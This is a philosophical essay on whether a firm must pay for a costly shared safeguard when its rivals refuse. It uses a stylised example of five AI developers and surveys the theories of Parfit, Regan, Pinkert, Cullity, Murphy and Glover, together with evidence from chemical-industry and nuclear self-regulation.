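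Nefsky's account would matter to a firm that was less certain of the outcome. In an earlier example, either all four rivals will adopt or none will, so the firm's own safeguard can never be pivotal. But the industry might either reach its goal or miss it for lack of adopters, so the firm's safeguard could help in Nefsky's sense.

Fanciullo tests this idea with a version of the desert example in which one machine will release either 9,999 pints of water or none. Someone with the one remaining pint seems to meet Nefsky's condition, but adding that pint looks pointless. Nefsky's defenders could reply that a machine does not act, so there cannot be a lack of acts. Fanciullo thinks it implausible that a reason to contribute should depend on whether the other contributors are people or machines. The same doubt arises about four rivals who always move together.

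Asker adds that Nefsky wants reasons weighty enough to outweigh minor pleasures and conveniences, and argues that her account cannot provide them in every case it is meant to cover. A firm would need a much weightier reason to spend $100m than a person needs to give up a minor pleasure or convenience.

### Playing a part that nobody else will play

According to Pinkert, Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) holds that each agent should find out who else is prepared to cooperate, identify the best thing the cooperators can do together given how the non-cooperators will behave, and do their part in it.

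In the shared-risk case, the best plan depends on how many firms are willing. With one, two or three, none should pay, because the industry would miss the threshold anyway. With four, all should pay, and with five, only four should. The lone firm is a group of one, so under Regan's principle, as under act consequentialism, it should not pay. But to follow Regan's principle, unlike act consequentialism, a firm must ask its rivals whether they would join.

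Another paper in Campbell and Torpman's volume, by Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen, is about appeals to a cooperative stance. According to Campbell and Torpman, Bykvist and Jensen think that such appeals risk changing the topic to a situation in which agents can influence one another, and that even there cooperation may not be mandatory if it has realistic costs. The lone firm cannot influence its rivals and faces a large cost.

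Dietz (2016), in *What We Together Ought to Do*, allows that a set of people can have reasons as a group, even if they have never coordinated. In his example, two industrialists each hold a supply of a chemical. If both release it, global warming reverses. If neither does, warming kills millions of people. If only one does, the result is far more catastrophic than warming. Dietz argues that the two together ought to release it, but that a principle requiring each to release it whatever the other does would lead to disaster if only one obeyed. He concludes that someone has a reason to do their part in what a group ought to do only if the others will do theirs. On this view, a firm that would be bearing safety costs alone has no such reason to bear them.

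In *Reasons, Patterns, and Cooperation* (2008), Christopher Woodard holds the stronger view that someone can have a reason to play their part in a good pattern of action even when the others will not play theirs. Dietz rejects this view. If Woodard is right, the lone firm has some reason to adopt, because adoption by four firms is a good pattern. Other reasons can outweigh it, and in Dietz's chemical example they obviously would.

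A lot then depends on how strong the reason is. One way to measure its strength is by the firm's share of the good that the whole pattern would do. Four safeguards are worth $8bn a year, so the firm's share would be $2bn, which would outweigh $100m and make premise 3 false. But Parfit rejects this "Share-of-the-Total View", as he calls it, because it can have absurd implications. If the reason instead grows weaker as the pattern becomes less likely, it vanishes when the rivals are certain to refuse. Someone who wants to use Woodard's view against premise 3 needs a way to measure the reason that avoids both results.

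### What the firm would do if its rivals paid

Pinkert's own solution requires an agent to act optimally in the actual world and also to be such that she would act optimally whatever the others did. Ann and Ben both fail the second part, because each would pollute even if the other produced cleanly. Polluting is still the right act for each of them, since it saves 100 jobs, but Pinkert thinks their willingness to pollute in either case shows a defect of character, namely that they don't care properly about the workers and the fishermen.

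On this view, the lone firm acts rightly by not paying, but it must also be willing to adopt the safeguard if exactly three rivals do. If it would refuse even then, it is morally flawed, although refusing now is not wrong. Outsiders could look for signs of this willingness, such as a plan for installing the safeguard and engineers who know how to do it.

Pinkert suggests that agents may also have to show others that they are willing to cooperate. An arms dealer could sign a contract not to supply the warlord if enough other dealers sign too. She could also just stop selling to him to show the other dealers that she is willing, even if this would not reduce the number of weapons he buys. In the shared-risk case, this would mean a firm bearing safety costs alone as a signal. But Pinkert admits that a duty to signal can conflict with doing good when nobody else is interested and the signal is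 costly. The lone firm can instead make a conditional commitment at little expense.

Forcehimes and Semrau (2015), in *The Difference We Make*, object that Pinkert's two requirements can conflict. They imagine a man who is about to kill 20 children but will release 19 if you kill one yourself. Killing the child has the best consequences, but it might harden you so much that you would act badly in other situations. In their more ordinary example, the time Ann spends developing a robust character is time she can't spend running her factory well. The lone firm could face a small version of this problem. If it keeps a team ready in case its rivals agree, and they never do, it wastes the team's salaries too.

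They also ask how Ann and Ben came to be so stubborn. If Ann arranged in advance to be unable to produce cleanly, act consequentialists can condemn her for doing so. If she became stubborn only because Ben already was, Ben cannot use her stubbornness as a defense.

This objection matters for the five firms because once two refuse, at most three can adopt, which puts the goal out of reach. A firm that refuses after that can say its refusal changed nothing, but the first two cannot, unless they knew in advance that others would refuse anyway. If every firm claims to have refused only because two others already had, at least two of them are wrong about the order. So a firm may be right that paying would achieve nothing today, even though its refusal helped bring that about.

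Dietz has a different complaint about appeals to character. When a group does something worse than it could have, he thinks it is obvious that the members together should not have done it, not just that they should have been better people. He could say this about the five firms, but on his view it doesn't follow that any one of them should have paid alone.

### Rules for everyone

In the simplest version of rule consequentialism, people ought to follow the set of rules that would have the best consequences if everyone complied. If the choice is between a rule that every developer adopts the safeguard and a rule that none does, the first is far better, because five safeguards cost $500m and save $8bn. The lone firm would then have to pay for its safeguard, even though nobody else is following the rule.

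Pinkert calls verdicts like this reckless. The same theory would require Ann to produce cleanly while Ben pollutes, which would destroy 100 jobs without saving any fish. A rule consequentialist can avoid this by adding the right condition to the rule. If the rule is to adopt if at least three rivals do, all five firms could refuse and still comply, because the condition would not be met for any of them. A better rule is to adopt unless you know that at least two rivals will refuse. If every firm followed that rule, none would have grounds to invoke the exception, and all five would adopt. If a firm knows that the other four will refuse, the exception excuses it from adopting alone.

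Judging rules by what would happen if everyone complied gives no way to choose between exceptions for cases where others don't. Suppose a rule requires a firm to adopt a safeguard unless two rivals will refuse, in which case it must scrap every other safeguard as well. If everyone complied, this rule would work as well as one with a sensible exception, because nobody would ever reach the absurd second part. Critics of rule consequentialism call this an ideal world objection. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker instead assesses rules by what would happen if the overwhelming majority of people accepted them, so the rules he favours must work even when some people don't comply.

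A rule consequentialist might still leave out the exception because firms would abuse it, since each would have a motive to predict that its rivals will refuse. Pinkert discusses a similar argument by Dale Jamieson, who thinks that tracking what others do and calculating the best response tends to fail in large environmental problems, partly because it makes people cynical. Jamieson concludes that people should reduce their own contributions to such problems whatever others do. Pinkert replies that this is plausible when the sacrifice is small, such as driving a smaller car, but that acting alone can require a much larger sacrifice, as it would for Ann. He also expects the psychological effects to be weaker for institutions than for individuals. Both points apply to a company with a $100m bill.

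Immanuel Kant calls the principle on which someone acts a maxim. His universal law test forbids acting on a maxim that you could not also will everyone to follow. Some maxims fail the test because a world in which everyone followed them is inconceivable. Others fail because such a world is conceivable but nobody could rationally want it.

Suppose the firm's maxim is to skip any safeguard that costs more than it saves the firm. We can easily imagine every developer doing this, but each firm would then have an expected loss of $200m a year, compared with a total cost of $140m if all five adopted the safeguard. A firm that wants to avoid disaster at the lowest cost to itself has reason not to want such a world, so the maxim arguably fails.

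The firm could instead act on the maxim of skipping a safeguard only when it knows that too few others will adopt it to make it effective, and otherwise doing its part. If everyone followed this maxim, no firm would exploit another's restraint or spend money on a useless safeguard. A firm could consistently will that. It might prefer that everyone adopt the safeguard, but the maxim doesn't prevent that.

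Kant's test applies to the maxim on which a firm really acts, so a firm can't pass it just by adding conditions to the maxim it states. We can ask whether the firm would adopt if three rivals already had. If it would still refuse, it isn't acting on the conditional maxim. Pinkert asks much the same question, but for Kant the answer affects whether the firm acts wrongly. Two firms could therefore both decline to pay and only one of them act wrongly. That firm would not have to pay $100m to avoid acting wrongly, because it could decline on the conditional maxim instead.

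### The recreational drive

In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) considers someone who drives a gas-guzzling car just for fun. He looks for a moral principle that would make the drive wrong because of climate change, and concludes that the driver has no obligation to stay at home. He allows that not driving might be morally better, and that people who don't waste gas deserve praise.

He tests one candidate principle at a time, checking whether it is plausible and whether it applies. This also helps with the lone firm, because principles that apply to it tend to rule out too much elsewhere. One such principle is that an act is wrong when things would go badly if everyone did the same. If everyone became a dentist, nobody would grow food, but becoming a dentist is not wrong. The principle would permit it if the description of the act could include that enough other people still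 farm. But then a firm could also include that its rivals won't adopt the safety measure.

Sinnott-Armstrong also doubts that a government's duty always passes to individuals when the government neglects it. A citizen doesn't have to repair a bridge alone if the state stops maintaining it, but parents probably should teach their own children to read if the state stops doing so. In the shared-risk case, the safeguard is like the bridge because one firm's effort produces no usable part of the good.

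*What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2018), a later defence, limits the claim to reasonable amounts of greenhouse gas. The paper considers the objections that such a drive displays a vice, contributes to harm, has negative expected value or exceeds the driver's fair share of emissions.

The objection about expected value uses an approach that, as Asker notes, Avram Hiller and John Broome have applied to climate change. On this approach, even a small chance that the extra emissions will do serious harm counts against the drive. They may well be right about the drive. But the lone firm knows that its safeguard has no chance of preventing a disaster, so their argument gives it no reason to pay. A defender of premise 3 can therefore accept that Sinnott-Armstrong is wrong about driving.

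### Which theories reach a firm that is truly alone

The theories divide according to whether they need some prospect that other firms will contribute.

| View | What it needs from the other firms | What it implies for the lone firm |
|---|---|---|
| Act consequentialism | Some chance that the payment will be pivotal | It should spend the money elsewhere |
| Parfit on joint benefits | A belief that enough will adopt | No duty to pay |
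| Nefsky on helping | A possibility that enough will adopt | No reason to pay |
| Regan | Enough firms willing to cooperate | No duty to pay |
| Dietz | The others doing their part | No reason to pay |
| Pinkert | Enough adopters before it has to pay | No duty to pay, but it must be ready to |
| Kant, with a conditional maxim | Enough adopters for the safeguard to work | No duty to pay |
| Woodard | Nothing | Some reason to pay, of uncertain weight |
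| Parfit on joint harms, if every member acts wrongly | Nothing | A duty to pay |
| Simple rule consequentialism | Nothing | A duty to pay |

Only the views in the last two rows contradict premise 3, though Woodard's would too if the reason were strong enough. They imply that morality can require people to waste resources. The lone firm would have to spend $100m every year for as long as its rivals kept refusing, while the risk stayed at 10%, even if the same money could save 20 lives elsewhere. Ann would have to put her workers out of a job, and one of Dietz's industrialists would have to cause a catastrophe.

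A defender could reply that a duty to contribute gives way whenever something more valuable is at stake. This answers the cases of Ann and the industrialist, but it also releases the firm from the duty whenever it has a better use for $100m, and most firms could find one. The defender could instead limit the duty to cheap contributions, where Jamieson's worry about cynicism and self-serving predictions is strongest. That may be a sensible rule for a firm whose safeguard costs a few thousand dollars, but premise 3 is about serious costs.

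## What fairness asks of a firm when no rival contributes

A firm can owe something to its rivals as well as to the public. If four firms have each paid $100m for a safeguard that also protects a fifth, and the fifth doesn't pay, the four can complain that it is treating them unfairly, even if a fifth payment would do no good. Fairness would then be a moral reason to pay, separate from the collective goal, and premise 1 would be false even in the shared-risk case.

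### Fair play and free riding

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who restrict their own freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to the same restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls developed this idea into a duty of fair play. In his 1964 version, the duty applies when a scheme produces benefits only if nearly everyone cooperates, cooperating requires some sacrifice from each person, and anyone who knows the others will keep cooperating can share the benefits without helping. Someone who has accepted the benefits must then do his part.

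The word "accepted" is hard to apply to the five firms, because no developer can decline a lower risk of disaster. Robert Nozick objected to the idea that people could put others in their debt by pressing benefits on them. Cullity (1995), in *Moral Free Riding*, illustrates the worry with elves who repair a stranger's shoes overnight, do it well, and send a bill. The stranger owes them nothing. Cullity also describes a lake where pollution from the boats is harming the catch. Everyone agrees to stop polluting and pay for a clean-up except one fisherman, who says he never asked for these benefits. But Cullity judges him unfair, even though his pollution alone may be too slight to affect the fish.

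Cullity's explanation starts from a passenger who rides public transport without a ticket. She harms nobody, but she gives herself a privilege that exists only because other people give it up. He concludes that she is unfair because she depends on other people's willingness to pay and isn't willing to pay herself, and that the same is true of the fisherman. Her choice to board doesn't explain the unfairness, he argues, because honest passengers also choose to board, and someone who gets on meaning to pay, but keeps her money when no conductor appears, is as unfair as someone who planned not to pay.

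Under Cullity's principle, it is unfair to refuse a scheme's demands in return for benefits one receives from it, sought or not, if three conditions hold. First, the person must still be better off after meeting the demands. Second, treating all comparable demands as binding must not leave practically everyone worse off. This condition rules out the elves' claim, since an economy in which anyone could bill anyone for unrequested work would be hopelessly inefficient. Third, the person's refusal must not be a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

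### How the verdict changes as rivals adopt

When no rival adopts the safeguard, the lone firm does not benefit from anyone's payment. It bears the same 10% risk as the others and claims no privilege that they have given up. *Participatory Moral Reasons* (Cullity, 2023) considers a beach where nobody picks up litter. Someone might still pick up their own, perhaps to encourage others or to express disapproval. But complaints of unfairness arise only when others are acting together and one person stays out. So fairness to rivals gives the lone firm no reason to pay.

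The verdict changes once three rivals have adopted, because the firm's payment is then pivotal and premise 2 is false. The risk stays at 10% until a fourth firm adopts, so a firm that holds out receives nothing from the $300m its rivals have spent, and Cullity's 1995 principle doesn't apply to it.

The rivals can complain as well. Cullity holds that when others are doing something worthwhile together, a person has a reason to join in on the same terms, whether or not joining makes a difference. He adds that a joint action is worthwhile only if it is likely enough to succeed. A firm can hardly use this condition to justify refusing, since the three safeguards will fail only because it refuses.

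Most of the people the safeguards protect are outside the industry, and Cullity thinks the term "free rider" fits such cases less well. Someone who won't help row a lifeboat to a drowning person isn't taking a free benefit from the rowers. The complaint against him is that he either doesn't care enough about the drowning person or prefers to leave the work to others.

A firm can answer the complaint if it has a reason for staying out that it would accept from anyone. One of Cullity's tests is whether the joint action would still be worthwhile if everyone had that reason. Four safeguards save society $8bn a year, so they would be worthwhile at any price below $2bn each. A firm that objects only to paying $100m therefore fails the test. A firm whose unusual systems raised its cost to $3bn would pass, because the safeguards would not be worthwhile if every firm faced that cost.

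When four firms adopt the safeguard, the fifth is free riding, because its rivals are paying to cut its expected loss by $160m a year. Rawls's principle may not apply to the fifth firm, because it never chose the benefit, but Cullity's does. However, a fifth safeguard would be useless. Cullity discusses a similar worry about "piling on", using Parfit's desert example. Once a thousand people have filled the tank, another pint would overflow, so nobody has a reason to add it. In his 1995 paper, he also lists wastefulness among the legitimate moral objections to a scheme.

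This frees the fifth firm from installing the safeguard, but not necessarily from paying. The four adopters could ask it for $20m each, so that all five firms split the $400m cost equally, at $80m each. The fifth firm would still be $80m a year better off than if nobody had adopted, and it could no longer object that its money was being wasted.

### Paying for firms that refuse

Suppose three of the four rivals would install the safeguard if somebody else paid for it. One firm could then cut the risk to 2% by spending $400m a year, including $300m on its rivals' safeguards. Society would gain $8bn. The firm's own expected losses would fall by $160m, so it would be $240m worse off.

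*Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (Murphy 2000) gives the best-known argument that a firm need not bear safety costs alone. Utilitarianism tells people to keep helping until helping more would hurt them as much as it benefited others. If most people do nothing, those who comply must do the others' shares as well as their own. Murphy thinks this is the theory's real fault, and that the duty to help others belongs to people collectively. He therefore proposes a compliance condition. As a review of the book puts it, what morality demands of someone who complies should not exceed what it would demand if everyone complied.

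The opposing view is that people must sometimes do the share that others leave undone. In one example, two adults stand beside a shallow pond in which two children are drowning. One adult walks away. The other pulls out one child and then goes home, saying that the second child was the other adult's share. Almost everyone would condemn this. *Against Collective Consequentialism* (DiGiovanni 2012) is one of the works that reject the compliance condition.

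The pond case shows that a fair share can't be an absolute limit when a life is at stake and the extra burden is wet clothes. It is weaker evidence that a firm must pay $300m every year for competitors who could afford the safeguard themselves. If rivals knew that a conscientious firm would always cover for them, each would also have a new reason to refuse. Still, a disaster would cost $100bn, so a firm that could pay for the whole safeguard without much trouble can't dismiss the demand just by saying that others owe the money.

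None of this exempts the lone firm from paying for its own safeguard. Its share is $100m whether four rivals adopt or none does, and Murphy's limit rules out only demands for more than that. The firm might object that paying would leave it worse off than under full compliance, with a total expected cost of $300m a year instead of $140m. But its rivals' failure to contribute has already raised its expected cost to $200m before it pays anything. Capping its total expected cost at the full-compliance level would therefore release it from every contribution, including useful ones.

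Murphy's condition, however, limits how much the firm must spend without giving it a reason to spend that much. His principle concerns benefiting people, and a safeguard adopted by one firm alone benefits nobody. If the firm owes $100m for the good of others, then under that principle it should spend the money where it could help.

### A promise to adopt if others do

Even when a firm isn't required to pay for safety, it may still be required to be willing to pay. Cullity's *Public goods and fairness* (2008) argues that it can be wrong not to be prepared to pay for public goods, even if one never receives them. Pinkert reached a similar conclusion about Ann and Ben from their characters. On Cullity's approach, an unwilling firm already claims a privilege for itself, although its rivals haven't yet contributed anything it could exploit.

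A firm's readiness to contribute is hard to see from outside, so the firm can express it as a conditional commitment. Cullity thinks fairness also recommends this when others are hesitant. In a stag hunt, if the other hunters will stay at their posts only as long as nobody deserts, each hunter has a reason to make a similarly conditional commitment and no reason to risk going hungry alone.

The wording of the promise matters. Suppose each of the five firms promises to adopt after three others have adopted. All of them could keep this promise forever without anyone installing a safeguard, because each would be waiting for three others to go first. The promise has to depend on signatures. Each signatory could undertake to adopt on 1 January if at least three others have signed by then. Alternatively, each could require all four others to sign. If everyone keeps their word and nobody adopts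 without signing, a firm faces these expected yearly costs:

| Rivals that sign | Promise needs three others: firm signs | Promise needs three others: firm refuses | Promise needs all four others: firm signs | Promise needs all four others: firm refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | $200m | $200m | $200m | $200m |
| 3 | $140m | $200m | $200m | $200m |
| 4 | $140m | $40m | $140m | $200m |

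Either promise removes the risk of paying $100m for nothing because too few rivals joined. The $300m outcome, which made paying alone unattractive, doesn't appear in the table. A firm therefore can't justify refusing to sign by citing the cost of paying alone.

The promise conditional on three others signing still tempts a firm to refuse, because it saves $100m by doing so if all four rivals sign. Every firm might therefore delay in the hope of being the one that stays out. Making the promise conditional on all four rivals signing removes this temptation, and signing is then never worse than refusing. But it also gives every firm a veto, so if one rival will never sign, the industry stays at 10% even though the other four firms could have reached the goal without it.

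Neither promise protects a firm against rivals who sign and then cheat. Suppose exactly four firms have signed, and each of a firm's three partners will install the safeguard with probability h, independently of the others. The firm's safeguard works only if all three partners install theirs, which has probability h³. The firm breaks even when h³ is 0.625, so it has to be about 85.5% confident in each partner. At 90% it expects to gain about $17m a year, and at 80% it expects to lose about $18m. Society gains on average as long as h is above about 23%.

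A firm can reduce its partners' doubts by letting outsiders inspect its safeguard. Inspection costs far less than adopting the safeguard alone, and a firm that means to keep its promise gives up little by agreeing to it. If a firm asks others to rely on its word but won't let anyone check, its rivals have good reason to keep h low. Commercial secrecy may justify limiting what inspectors see, but it hardly justifies refusing to let anyone confirm that the safeguard exists.

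### Firms that oppose common rules

A law can bind firms that would never sign an agreement. Suppose a firm without the safeguard faces a fine of $250m a year and inspectors catch half of the offenders. The expected fine of $125m exceeds the $100m a firm can save by not adopting the safeguard, so adopting is cheaper whatever its rivals do. If all five firms adopt it, each is $60m a year better off than if none did. Where rivals operate in different countries, one national law may not reach them all, which is why the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez called for an international authority.

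Premise 3 doesn't excuse a firm from supporting such a law, even if the firm thinks its support would be as futile as a lone safeguard. The premise covers only serious costs, and writing to a legislator isn't one. The firm's support could also be valuable. The law would be worth $7.5bn a year to society after subtracting $500m for the five safeguards, so if the firm's support made it just 0.1 percentage points more likely to pass, that would be worth $7.5m a year.

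Suppose the firm lobbies against the law while saying that it can't be expected to act alone. Its claim about the safeguard is still true. With four rivals refusing to pay, its $100m would do nothing for the collective goal whether or not it lobbied, so it would be odd to conclude that it must spend the money to make up for its lobbying.

The firm can no longer defend its conduct as a whole with this claim, though, because its lobbying helps preserve the situation it cites as its excuse. Ann would be doing much the same if she arranged in advance to be unable to produce cleanly. The lobbying also undermines the firm's claim to be ready, because a law that made all four rivals adopt the safeguard would meet any condition the firm could reasonably set. The firm is obliged to stop lobbying, and if its lobbying defeated the law, it shares responsibility for a loss much larger than the price of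 its own safeguard.

A firm can fairly oppose a bill that exempts its main competitor or requires a safeguard that doesn't work, but it should be able to name a rule it would support. It is also responsible for what its trade association does with the firm's dues.

### Responsible Care

King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association originally existed to protect its members from harmful government regulation, and that it remained strongly committed to keeping outsiders from intervening. It launched Responsible Care, a large voluntary programme, in 1989, five years after the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another,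 so a careful company could do little alone to improve how the public saw it.

Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to keep reducing waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much. Firms assessed their own progress each year. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel firms that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time of the study.

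A scheme like this can go wrong if firms with poor records join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), or if members sign the codes and then make little effort (moral hazard). King and Lenox looked for both problems in government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and type of product.

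King and Lenox found that firms with higher emissions than others in their sector were more likely to be members. Members also improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but this result wasn't statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They are therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it didn't make them improve faster. Their models explained little of the variation in improvement, and members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more accurately.

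Total toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry still fell by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest, as one explanation, that the programme drew critics' attention to the firms outside it. Lenox later told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that public pressure and more efficient production were the main reasons for the industry's progress.

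A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found worse results. It followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Firms that chose to join may have differed from others in ways that also affected their pollution, so the study used factors that influenced whether a firm joined but shouldn't have directly affected a given plant's emissions, such as the characteristics of the firm's other plants. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of progress.

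The same researchers found nearly the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction. When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated only 0.66, though even that would save $180m a year. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both methods suggest that members became safer.

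A possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the firm's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas the harm from routine emissions falls mostly on other people. If so, the programme worked where members had their own reasons to follow the codes. That is discouraging for the shared-risk case, where 90% of the loss from a disaster falls outside the industry.

The programme may also have served its members better than the public. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one firm's accident did less harm to other chemical firms after the programme began. King and Lenox had already pointed out that the firms were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can do by changing what people think without changing what its members emit. A voluntary scheme can therefore solve the firms' collective action problem without solving the public's.

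Outside inspection didn't clearly fix this. The programme made third-party certification compulsory for all participants in 2005. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared 1,460 member and non-member facilities before and after the change, between 1995 and 2010, and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also didn't cover pollution, where the earlier results were worse. Still, a firm shouldn't treat a certificate as proof that its partners have really adopted a safeguard.

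### Nuclear power and the threat of a regulator

US nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. In a detailed 1994 study, Joseph Rees concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Every operator belonged to INPO, so he could not compare members with outsiders, as the studies of chemical plants did. Other changes after Three Mile Island may also account for some of the reduction.

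King and Lenox use Rees's work to explain why INPO might have succeeded where Responsible Care struggled. Fewer companies were involved, and government regulation reduced the competition between them. INPO could also call on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, which Rees described as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Under Responsible Care, a chemical firm that ignored the codes risked embarrassment at a meeting of chief executives.

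The example has only five developers, but they compete harder than the nuclear operators did, and nobody can shut them down. King and Lenox suggest that schemes may need penalties imposed by informed outsiders, partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the Tuck School of Business's summary of King's research, likewise says that effective programmes rely on pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of government regulation.

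A firm that promises to adopt safety measures once three rivals join a scheme like the early Responsible Care may still end up bearing the safety costs alone, since membership in that scheme showed little about what a firm was doing. The firm can reasonably make its commitment conditional on its rivals accepting inspection and a penalty for cheating, provided that it accepts the same terms.

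## When the safeguard serves other moral goals as well

In the mixed case, the safeguard saves 20 of the firm's users a year whatever its rivals do. Premise 1, that the collective goal is the only moral reason to pay, is therefore false in this case.

The firm may also have duties not to harm people, not to put them at risk without their consent, to keep its promises and not to take part in a collective wrong. It doesn't owe all of these duties to the same people, and how much it must spend on the safeguard depends on which of them apply.

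### Deaths among users and bystanders

Suppose a landlord knows that the boiler in one of his flats leaks carbon monoxide. If he does nothing and a tenant dies, he has done more than fail to rescue someone, because he owns the boiler and was charging rent for the flat. The firm is in a similar position, because its own product kills 30 of its users a year and it could prevent 20 of those deaths. It therefore owes its users the safeguard.

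This duty doesn't depend on the total outcome the way an act consequentialist's duties do. If a charity could save 40 strangers with the same $100m, an act consequentialist would tell the firm to pay the charity and let the 20 users die. Few people would accept this reasoning from the landlord. He may give money to a hospital, but he has to fix the boiler first, because his tenants have a claim on him that the patients don't.

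Some products also kill people who never chose to use them. If the firm's AI steers cars, some of the people it kills will be pedestrians. The firm owes them at least as much care as it owes its users, since they may get nothing from the product and can't protect themselves by switching to another one.

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, gives an example that answers a firm that might say a one-in-a-million risk to each user is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. The next week the bandits have scruples, so each takes a single bean from every plate. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so no bandit takes enough from anyone to notice, but the villagers lose their whole lunch again. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, someone whose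 act has too small an effect to notice has still caused a fraction of the harm, which he calls the principle of divisibility. By this principle, a firm that spreads 20 avoidable deaths over 30 million people has still caused 20 deaths.

The principle covers only harms that are a matter of degree, so it doesn't apply to the shared-risk case, where the goal of reaching four adopters is what Glover calls an absolute threshold.

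A duty not to harm can't require a seller to remove every risk. Ten users a year still die with the safeguard in place, and if saving one of them would cost $2bn, the firm could reasonably decline. It is hard to say exactly where the duty ends.

### When users leave for rivals

The safeguard saves 20 lives only if all 30 million users stay. It might make the product slower or more expensive, and some users might then move to rivals whose products still kill one user in a million each year. If 6 million leave, 8 of the 24 million who stay will die and so will 6 of those who left. That is 14 deaths instead of 30, so the safeguard saves 16 lives at a cost of $6.25m each, not counting lost revenue. If everyone leaves, 30 people will die, the same number as without the safeguard.

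| Users who leave | Deaths among those who stay | Deaths among those who leave | Total deaths | Lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | $5m |
| 6 million | 8 | 6 | 14 | 16 | $6.25m |
| 15 million | 5 | 15 | 20 | 10 | $10m |
| 24 million | 2 | 24 | 26 | 4 | $25m |
| 30 million | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 | – |

If rivals' products are as safe as the firm's was before the safeguard, the safeguard doesn't put any user at greater risk. Those who stay are safer, and those who leave face the same risk as before. But if rivals' products are more dangerous, users who leave face a greater risk. If those products kill two users in a million, the safeguard saves only 10 lives when 6 million people leave and none when 12 million leave. If more than 12 million leave, the safeguard increases the number of deaths.

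Lost revenue matters a great deal to the firm, but most of it is not a loss to society, because it goes to rivals when users switch.

### Comparison with the official value of a life

Governments publish figures to help them decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives a figure of $14.2m for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. The department bases this on what people will pay to reduce risks to their own lives. If a million people would each pay $14.20 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, together they would pay $14.2m to prevent one expected death.

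By this standard the safeguard is well worth its cost at $5m or $6.25m per life. It has to save just over seven lives a year to be worth $100m, and it saves that many unless more than about 19.4 million of the 30 million users leave.

The same figure suggests that users who understood the risk would want the safeguard. It costs $3.33 a year for each of the 30 million users, and the reduction in risk is worth about $9.47 to each of them. Even if 6 million left, the remaining 24 million could cover the whole bill for only $4.17 each. A firm that expects to lose users over the price should first tell them what the extra money buys.

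Officials don't always agree on a single value for a life. In 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing children's lives at twice the adult figure, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi's comment that there was "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach. If the proposal was right and the firm's users were children, the safeguard would need to save only about half as many lives to be worth its cost as it would if they were adults.

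If the safeguard cost $400m, or $20m per life, it would fail the comparison even if no users left, but the firm might still have to install it. The comparison adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Without the safeguard, the firm would keep the $400m and 20 of its users would die. Someone who would pay no more than $14.20 to escape a risk hasn't agreed that a company may impose the risk on them and keep the savings. Similarly, the landlord couldn't defend himself by showing that a new boiler cost slightly more than the official value of his tenant's life.

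If the landlord can't afford a new boiler, he should stop letting the flat. Similarly, a firm that can't afford to make its product acceptably safe can stop selling it, so the cost of the safeguard doesn't by itself entitle the firm to carry on without it.

### "If we do not, someone else will"

A firm that expects all its users to leave can argue that 30 people will die whatever it does, and that its choice affects only whose product kills them. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, making the same argument about arms in July 2002, when he said the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply".

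Glover discusses a scientist who is considering a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover notes that if this is a good defence, people could defend almost any wrong in the same way, because someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer.

Glover is a consequentialist, and he accepts that an act which really makes no difference isn't wrong. His main reply to people who argue that their act makes no difference is that they overlook side effects. If the scientist turns down the weapons job, he can look for more useful research. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and plans to work as slowly as he can get away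 with, he will have to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

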